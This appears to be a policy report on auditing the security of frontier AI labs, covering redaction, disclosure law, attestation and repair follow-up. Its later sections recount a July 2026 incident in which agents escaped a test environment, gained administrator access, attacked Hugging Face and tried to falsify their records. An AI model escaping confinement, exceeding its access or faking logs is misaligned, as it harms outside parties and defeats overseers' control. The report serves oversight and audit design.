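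When an intelligence agency takes part in the audit, its findings may go into a classified annex. This protects the agency's sources, but the engineer who has to make the repair may not be allowed to read the annex. Intelligence agencies often add a short unclassified passage that officials can pass on separately, such as "replace this model of network switch by June". The engineer can follow the instruction without knowing how the agency learned of the danger, but she can't judge whether another repair would work as well. Someone at the lab with a clearance should therefore read the annex and check her plan.

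### Redaction with reasons

According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, a developer may redact documents it must publish, such as its safety framework, where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the removed text for five years.

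If Larkfield replaces a paragraph with the words "maximum speed of outgoing traffic, removed because it would help a thief plan a theft", readers learn what kind of fact is missing and can judge whether the reason makes sense. A black bar wouldn't tell them what was removed or why, and a silent cut would be worse because they wouldn't know anything was missing.

DLA Piper explains that Illinois gives developers similar discretion over the audit reports they will have to publish. State officials also receive only the redacted copy, so they may have no more information than a journalist when they begin to assess whether a lab broke the law. Auditors can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, according to Latham & Watkins, although the developer can restrict note-taking and copying.

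If a developer falls short, the auditors' report must also recommend improvements, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Those passages would be especially useful to a thief, but a lab would also want to hide them to avoid embarrassment, and "trade secrets" is a broad enough ground that it could justify many such redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending disagreements about redactions to arbitration, which would let the auditors object without publishing the passage themselves.

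Redactions also tend to stay in place after the reason for them has gone. An Illinois developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the report, and some repairs take longer, so it may have a good reason to hide a weakness in February that it repairs by June. SB 53 does not require a developer to restore the text once that reason has gone. A lab could fix this by giving each redaction a date on which the auditors decide whether it is still necessary. The original text should still exist then. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, describes a duty to keep an unredacted copy while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

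### Warning suppliers and other labs

If the auditors find a flaw in a supplier's product, Larkfield can't fix it alone. The usual method is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the supplier privately and sets a date for publishing the details. This gives the supplier time to write a fix and a reason not to ignore the problem. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. If the date arrives and there is no fix, the finder has to choose between publishing, which helps attackers, and waiting, which shows suppliers that they can miss the deadline.

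A deadline for publishing makes little sense when the mistake is in Larkfield's own network. If Larkfield still hadn't closed the contractor's access after 90 days, publishing the details would help someone steal the weights. The auditors should go to the independent board committee instead and, if that fails, to whichever authority the contract or the law allows them to tell.

Since July 2026, the US government has also accepted reports of software flaws through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House created under Executive Order 14409. Gold Eagle checks incoming reports and removes duplicates before sending them to VINCE, the system CISA already used for coordinated disclosure, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Participation is voluntary, according to The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. When Gold Eagle began, the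 administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to consider how the scheme handles liability and confidentiality before they take part. Larkfield could reasonably use it to report a flaw in a common network switch, but should not submit a list of its own weaknesses.

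Other labs need only the pattern, which they can exchange, for example, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. But the members are also competitors, so each has a reason to share less than it receives. Removing a lab's name from a warning does little to hide who sent it. If one lab in a group of five sends an anonymous warning, each of the others can exclude itself and has only four possible senders to consider. Knowing other facts, such as which lab has just moved its storage, may reduce that to one.

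The more members a sector body has, the better it can hide which one a warning came from. American banks have had such a body since 1999, and it now has thousands of members. A similar body for AI could include cloud companies and chip makers as well as labs. Its staff could collect warnings from several members, hold them for a few weeks and send them out together. More members also means more people who might leak a warning, so warnings should leave out anything that would help an attacker. Similarly, from January 2027 California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report that combines and anonymises the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, though it may struggle to conceal which lab had which problem.

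### Legal protection and the 2015 information-sharing law

A lab's lawyers may object to sharing any of this, because a written admission of weakness could turn up in a lawsuit or a newspaper. In the United States, the main legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015 (not to be confused with the agency CISA). Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) summarises its protections. Companies that share cybersecurity information with each other are exempt from antitrust liability for doing so. The information is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, sharing it doesn't waive legal privilege or trade secret protection, and federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes. The Act also limits how regulators may use it, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing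 Act of 2015 through September 2026*.

These protections apply only to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The law's definition of an indicator includes security vulnerabilities, so the route from the contractor's account to the weights would probably qualify, but the auditors' opinion that the board neglects security probably would not. Larkfield should therefore have its lawyers check the finding, then send it without the rest of the report.

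In early December 2026 the law was in force but due to expire on December 11. Its recent history is untidy:

- **September 30, 2025:** The law's original ten-year term ended, and it lapsed during a government shutdown.
- **November 12, 2025:** Congress revived it until January 30, 2026.
- **February 3, 2026:** After another brief lapse, the president signed an extension to September 30. It applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).
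- **September 2026:** Congress included a further extension in a stopgap funding bill, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported.

The House version of the yearly defence bill would extend the law through 2035, and the trade associations want the final bill to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But a Senate vote to begin debate failed in July, and Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, has held up a long-term renewal because he wants it to address free speech. Congress may pass another short-term renewal first. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reported in early December that Congress was negotiating a funding extension into late March, and earlier funding extensions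 also extended the law.

It is hard to tell how much another lapse would matter. Industry groups warned that it would put Gold Eagle at risk. But the October 2025 lapse seems to have had little effect on how much companies shared, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. That may be because companies expected Congress to restore the protections, or because much of what they share is routine. An admission that someone may have stolen a frontier model is not routine, and a cautious lawyer could well delay it. Larkfield should agree in advance with the FBI and CISA on how it would report a theft during a lapse, including which exemptions from freedom-of-information law would still apply.

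SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from California's public records law: reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of the risk from a lab's internal use of its models, and reports from employees whom SB 53 protects. Voluntary security audits are not on that list, so a lab should check whether another exemption covers its audit before sending it to a California agency.

### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

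Cryptography can sometimes let a lab prove a narrow claim without revealing the evidence. The simplest method is a commitment, in which the auditors combine their full report with a long random number and publish the hash. An oversight body that later receives the report and the number can confirm that nobody has changed the report since. The random number prevents guessing when the text is short. If the auditors hashed only "SL2" or "SL3", anyone could hash both and see which one matched.

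A hardware attestation is a statement signed by a chip, unlike the auditor's opinion that usually goes by the name attestation. It works in four steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software it loads.
3. An outsider sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs this number together with the hash. The fresh number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.
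4. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

Larkfield could use this to show that a server holding its weights runs only software the auditors have examined. It could also release the decryption key only to machines that pass the check. Major chip makers already sell hardware that can do this. The signature doesn't show that the approved software is free of flaws, or that no other server has a copy of the weights. People with physical access can also defeat some of these chips. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from recent Intel and AMD systems. An attestation from a leased data centre is therefore less reliable if nobody has checked who can open the server cabinets.

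In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Larkfield wants to show that two people approved each request to open the weights, while keeping their names secret. It publishes a commitment to its approval log, then runs an agreed program that searches the log for missing approvals. Larkfield then produces a proof that the program ran on exactly that log and found none. Anyone can check the proof quickly without seeing the log.

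Producing the proof is much slower than running the program. If it takes a million times as long, a search that normally takes a hundredth of a second would take just under three hours, which is fine for a log of 10,000 approvals. A search that normally takes an hour, perhaps through a large store of network traffic, would take 114 years on the same machine. Better methods and more machines shorten the time, but a lab can't yet prove things about its whole network this way.

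| Technique | What it can prove | What it can't prove | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Nobody has changed the report since the auditors signed it | That the report is right | Yes, easily |
| Signed hardware attestation | A particular chip runs particular software | That the software is secure or that no other copy exists | Yes, on suitable hardware with good physical security |
| Zero-knowledge proof about a small log | The log follows a stated rule | That the log is complete and honest | Yes, with specialists |
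| Zero-knowledge proof about a whole network | In principle, that many rules hold at once | That the lab included every system | No |

For now these techniques can reduce what auditors have to publish or take away, but they can't replace a search for forgotten copies.

### Secret findings and secret criteria

People disagree about whether secrecy protects a lab's security or hides its failures, and there is evidence for both. Publishing the known weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents would do real damage. But OpenAI did not tell the public when an outsider got into its internal messages in 2023. The New York Times reported the break-in more than a year later and said the company had not told the FBI either. OpenAI reportedly reasoned that no customer data was involved and that the hacker had no known link to a foreign government. That reasoning may have been right, but nobody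 outside the company could check it.

Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A lab should design its weight store this way, although some other defences, such as guards' routines and alarm thresholds, work better when thieves don't know them. Still, if a lab argues that describing its defences in general terms would endanger them, the defences are probably weak.

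The White House faced a version of this dispute in August 2026 over its framework for examining powerful models before release. Officials discussed the framework with leading companies on August 4 but did not plan to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision baffling and objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". The framework covers tests of models, not the security of labs, but an audit standard could raise the same problem.

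*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports different complaints from other critics. The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a rulebook can't protect the public if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, feared the rules would amount to an arbitrary licensing regime. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work where people could see and question it. Smaller labs worried that customers would prefer models that looked government-approved. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the terms that reportedly decide which models the framework covers.

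A Semafor column partly defends the secrecy. It concedes that nobody would accept secret safety tests for drugs or cars, but argues that the science of testing models is too young for there to be much to hide, and that the framework mainly gives the government early notice of what is coming. That notice could help governments with both hacking and defence, which they prefer to keep private.

Secrecy is justified for some parts of the framework. If labs knew the questions in the classified benchmark, they could train their models to give reassuring answers, and the questions might also reveal which attacks the government fears or plans. These risks don't justify hiding which models are covered or what happens after a bad result. If anything, the fact that the science is young is a reason to publish, because outside researchers could then point out mistakes.

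The dispute is easier to resolve if findings and criteria are treated separately. A finding describes one weakness in one place, and until the weakness is fixed, publishing it helps thieves far more than it helps the public. Criteria state what every lab has to achieve, and readers can't interpret a result such as "Larkfield passed" without them. Publishing criteria does help thieves slightly, because they learn roughly what to expect at a lab that meets them. But RAND's levels and the draft SL5 standard are already public, and any attacker who could defeat SL3 could work out most of what it involves.

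American nuclear regulation strikes about the right balance between openness and secrecy. Federal rules describe in general terms the attackers a plant must stop, but the exact number of attackers and their weapons are secret. The regulator also withholds details of weaknesses at particular plants. For AI labs, a government could likewise publish the classes of attacker, the grading rules and the auditors' qualifications, but withhold the dates of surprise tests, the testers' planned methods and the details of unrepaired flaws.

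Deciding whether to publish the grade itself is harder, because thieves can use a low grade to choose which lab to attack. A lab should have a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to make repairs before the auditors publish its grade. They should then publish it even if it is still low, because capable spies can probably discover weak security without it, while customers, investors and legislators usually can't.

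### Leaks, shareholders and the temptation not to look

A lab that publishes nothing can't keep its grade secret forever. A short official summary would have served OpenAI, Anthropic and the public better than the press report of the two companies' ratings in December 2026. Larkfield can discourage leaks of the full report by wording each reader's copy slightly differently, so that a leaked passage identifies its source. This may also frighten someone who wants to report wrongdoing, so the lab should tell staff in writing that they may take a finding to the board committee or to the authorities named by law. It should never use the marked copies to trace someone who did.

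Shareholders also have a claim to the findings, particularly before a lab first sells shares to the public. The model weights may be among the lab's most valuable assets, and investors would want to know if a rival might have a copy. US securities law requires the company to describe the main risks in its prospectus, and the company shouldn't present something as hypothetical once it has happened. In 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million after the Securities and Exchange Commission found that it had described cyber risks as hypothetical despite knowing of two intrusions.

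Investors don't need technical details such as the name of the affected server. Companies already listed in the United States must report a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but they can leave out technical details that would hamper their response. The Attorney General can also allow a delay for national security. If Larkfield planned to sell shares in April 2027, it could tell buyers that an audit had found a weakness in access to its newest model and that its records were not enough to rule out copying. If the weakness had not been fixed, Larkfield should postpone the sale, because it would otherwise have to either mislead investors or alert thieves. Large investors should get the same text as everyone else. Briefing a few funds privately would be unfair to other buyers and would increase the risk of a leak.

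A lab can only report flaws it knows about, so if every serious finding leads to bad publicity, a lawsuit or a fine, the easiest way to have fewer findings is to test less. American companies already do something similar after break-ins. Their lawyers often hire the investigators so that courts will treat the findings as privileged, and sometimes ask them not to write a report. This helps the company in court but leaves its engineers with less information to work from.

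A duty to report flaws therefore works best alongside a duty to look for them. If the rules set a minimum amount of testing each year, a lab can't avoid having flaws to report by cancelling red-team tests. Penalties should fall mainly on labs that hide a finding or leave it unrepaired, because fining labs for what they find punishes those that search hardest. The 2015 law's limits on how regulators use shared information help protect labs that report, as long as Congress keeps renewing them.

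A newspaper table that only counted findings would favour the labs that test least. Larkfield's public summary should therefore give the number of person-months the testers worked alongside the number of serious weaknesses they found and how many are still open.

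## Following up: repairs, repeat tests and reviews after an incident

Publishing the number of open findings gives Larkfield a reason to close them. Someone still has to decide what to fix first, pay for the repairs and check that they worked.

### From a finding to a tested repair

Larkfield should rank its findings by how capable an attacker must be to exploit them and how close they would bring the attacker to the model weights. A complete route to the weights should rank above any isolated flaw, even one that scanning software rates as critical. Each finding needs one owner with the authority and budget to fix it, because two departments that share a finding may each wait for the other.

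| Finding | Owner | Protection until the repair | Deadline | What the auditors repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forgotten backup server holds the weights behind a weak password | Head of infrastructure | Disconnect the server the same day | One week | The search for stray copies, at every site |
| One administrator can raise the egress limit alone | Head of networks | Send every change to a second person's phone | 30 days | An attempt to raise the limit from each administrator's account, including emergency ones |
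| Approvers accept requests within ten seconds | Head of research | Have a second reviewer check a sample each week | 60 days | A batch of implausible requests, to see how many they refuse |
| Nobody has checked servers at a leased site for tampering | Head of hardware | Move the newest weights elsewhere | 90 days | An inspection of machines the auditors choose |

Temporary protections tend to become permanent because other work takes priority once the danger looks smaller. Larkfield should set an end date for each temporary measure, and the auditors should test these measures like any other defence.

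When an owner reports a repair, the auditors should repeat the original attack and then look for another way to reach the same target, because engineers can block exactly what the testers did without fixing the underlying mistake. For example, if a contractor could read a backup because a storage move preserved old permissions, other servers from the same move may have the same fault.

Larkfield may decide that some repairs cost too much and accept the risks instead, but this doesn't improve the grade. It should record each accepted risk with the reason, any partial protection, the name of the director who agreed and a date for reconsidering the decision. The head of security shouldn't be able to accept a serious risk alone, since he may be under pressure to keep research moving.

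### Who can force a lab to make a repair

Under a voluntary scheme, only people inside the company can order a repair. Larkfield's board can delay a launch or replace an executive. The auditors can refuse to raise the grade and, if their contract allows it, announce that a deadline has passed. The White House Accord calls for a board committee to make sure the company acts, but no official can step in if the committee does nothing. A large customer may have more influence, because it can make the repair a condition of its contract.

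Binding schemes add penalties, but these don't guarantee that a lab will make a particular repair. From 2028 Illinois can seek a fine from a lab that breaks its own framework, and the European Commission can already fine a provider for inadequate cybersecurity. A rich lab could pay the fine and still be slow to fix the weakness. Nuclear regulators have a stronger tool because a plant needs a licence to operate. No American regulator licenses frontier labs, so none can suspend a lab's licence until it fixes the system that stores its model weights.

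### How long a grade lasts

If Larkfield meets SL3 on June 30, by December it may have trained a more valuable model, opened a fourth data centre and replaced several administrators. Employees who change teams often keep their old permissions, so access can grow even when the number of staff doesn't. Attackers also improve, so a defence can fall a level even if nobody changes it. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI attributes new security gaps to human error, combinations of seemingly unrelated changes, and people who alter a system without realising it matters for security.

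METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", outside the company's control, but could not make them very robust. METR expected this finding to go out of date within months, because the report predicts that the deployments' robustness will increase substantially. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round of assessment from August to October. These assessments did not grade lab security, but the six-month interval is a sensible guide for how often to repeat security audits.

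A yearly audit leaves time for staged thefts and thorough searches, but a mistake made the day after it ends can last a year. If mistakes arise evenly through the year, the next audit is six months away on average. Reviews triggered by events are faster if someone recognises the event and tells the auditors. Continuous monitoring can catch a changed permission within minutes, but it finds only what its designers thought to look for, and the lab usually runs it. OpenAI recommends having AI agents constantly try to break a network's most important protections, which would be a useful addition if outsiders could see the results.

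A review triggered by a model's release comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved, so a review tied to its launch would never have happened.

Larkfield's contract could instead require it to tell the auditors within three days when any of the following happens:

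- Someone may have stolen weights, or an AI agent has left its test environment, even if it did no harm.
- An intruder or agent has gained administrator access to a shared research system.
- A clearly more capable model is about to receive tools, in training or internal use.
- Weights are about to move to a new data centre, cloud partner or country.
- Engineers have replaced a system that stores weights, controls access or confines agents.
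- A tenth of the people with access to weights have changed within three months, or the head of security has left.
- Researchers have published an attack on hardware or software that protects the weights.
- An employee has taken a serious security complaint to the board.
- A serious finding has passed its repair deadline.

Most of these events call for a few days' work on the affected systems, not a new audit. The auditors should also read the lab's incident log every month, because staff may not realise that an event is serious. METR wants companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

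### How confinement failed at OpenAI

The best-documented outside review of a security failure at a frontier lab covers the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI published its own account on August 26, and METR published another with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and METR's is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

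In general terms, the agents used a shared internal service to exchange messages and reach the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems using exposed credentials and unknown software flaws. OpenAI had given the test environment no direct internet access, but it let agents fetch software through this service, which had a connection of its own. OpenAI missed several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out:

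- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue.
- **July 5:** After the service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They rebuilt the service and closed the route they knew about.
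- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Just after midnight, Universal Time, agents were on the internet again.
- **July 17:** The day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected.
- **July 19:** Another alarm led to the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to the break-in the next day.

The repair of July 5 and 6 shows why auditors need to check more than the original route. On July 6, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, so the service might well have passed a quick test. Another team had noticed the message board in May, but the response leaders didn't understand its significance. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

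### What the outside reviewers could examine

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Teams from across the company, with the security firm CrowdStrike and other outside experts | Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher |
| Time | About five weeks, from July 19 to publication | Six days on site, in three visits between July 29 and August 16 |
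| Events covered | April to July 20, plus the response | June 26 to July 13, but almost entirely from July 7 |
| Evidence | Its own systems, records and staff | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 agent messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Subject | The intrusion, the failed safeguards, the models' behaviour and the repairs | Seven questions, mainly about how the agents behaved and why |

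Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on the main message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that agents had tried to falsify their own records. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked results in some places. All the fakes they spotted were small, obvious tests, and they saw no agent succeed in rewriting the original logs. Auditors who rely on logs should still take these attempts seriously, and labs should keep logs where agents can't reach them.

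The reviewers had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure data, so they had to request it. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger set. To check this set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Security auditors could use the same method to test whether a lab's access logs are complete.

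The three reviewers could not run the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol made mistakes and sometimes described the agents too charitably, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. A different company's model would have been a useful check.

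*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) was carried out under an agreement with OpenAI that excluded the questions that matter most to a security auditor: whether the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went and whether the planned repairs were adequate. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of OpenAI's security monitoring tools. An auditor would want to know what else those secrets gave access to, but these events were outside the reviewers' scope. The reviewers also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and could not confirm its claims.

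OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the reviewers' private report, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The reviewers stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They also admitted that not wanting to discourage labs from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting decisions.

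In the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader argued that nobody should call the review independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. Another called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. The second reader is right about the scope, but the reviewers published the review's limits in detail and got OpenAI to supply better evidence, so their conclusions about the agents' behaviour deserve much more trust than a company's word alone.

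### What changed, and whether anyone checked

OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had shut down all work with the main model's family by July 23, but on July 29 it found another version still running. The company said it had meanwhile stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it, and had also delayed its frontier reinforcement-learning runs.

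OpenAI set new conditions for work with its models:

- High-risk code must run in isolated virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls.
- High-risk work may not reach the internet directly or through another system. It may use only a stored copy of web content, and only where a task needs it.
- Training runs will have thresholds at which staff must contain a misbehaving model, correct it during the run or correct it before the next one.
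- Models that OpenAI uses only internally will also undergo alignment tests.
- Monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the teams on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they should pause the work.

OpenAI lists much of this under "Changes made" but describes several items as still in development, including a tool for quickly stopping evaluations across the company. Auditors should record these unfinished items as open.

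In August a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security, according to one unnamed person quoted in a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express. In November OpenAI said it was planning its next internal "security sprint". Anthropic moved product engineers to security in April, and in August it tightened its network controls and its conditions for partners that test its models.

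The August reports contain no independent confirmation that OpenAI's new confinement works. JFrog, which makes the software behind the shared service, helped validate the patches for its own product. CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings and suggest improvements, which is different from testing the finished repairs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An outside team could test this by staging a harmless escape from one of the new environments and timing the response.

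### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge on September 12. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitment as covering training, evaluation and deployment. Anthropic's pledge alone does not show what access anyone has received, but OpenAI's first arrangements are now public.

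On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce may use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but other critics make similar points. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

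OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, because an employee who needed permission to talk to most colleagues and could not read their messages would struggle to do the job.

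The arrangements cover security only where it overlaps with how models behave. The assessors may learn whether an agent could evade OpenAI's monitoring, but their announced tasks don't include checking who can copy the weights, whether a spy could bug a meeting room or whether the summer's repairs hold. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. The Accord's wording may be loose enough to allow this without an outside audit of OpenAI's defences.

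Labs could fill the gap by embedding a security auditor too, with permission to read alarms, system changes, repair records and internal messages. At OpenAI, such a person might have connected what one team saw in May with what another found on July 5. The auditor would be an attractive target for spies and might grow too friendly with the staff, so the lab should make the auditor's access read-only and the audit firm should replace the person every year or two.
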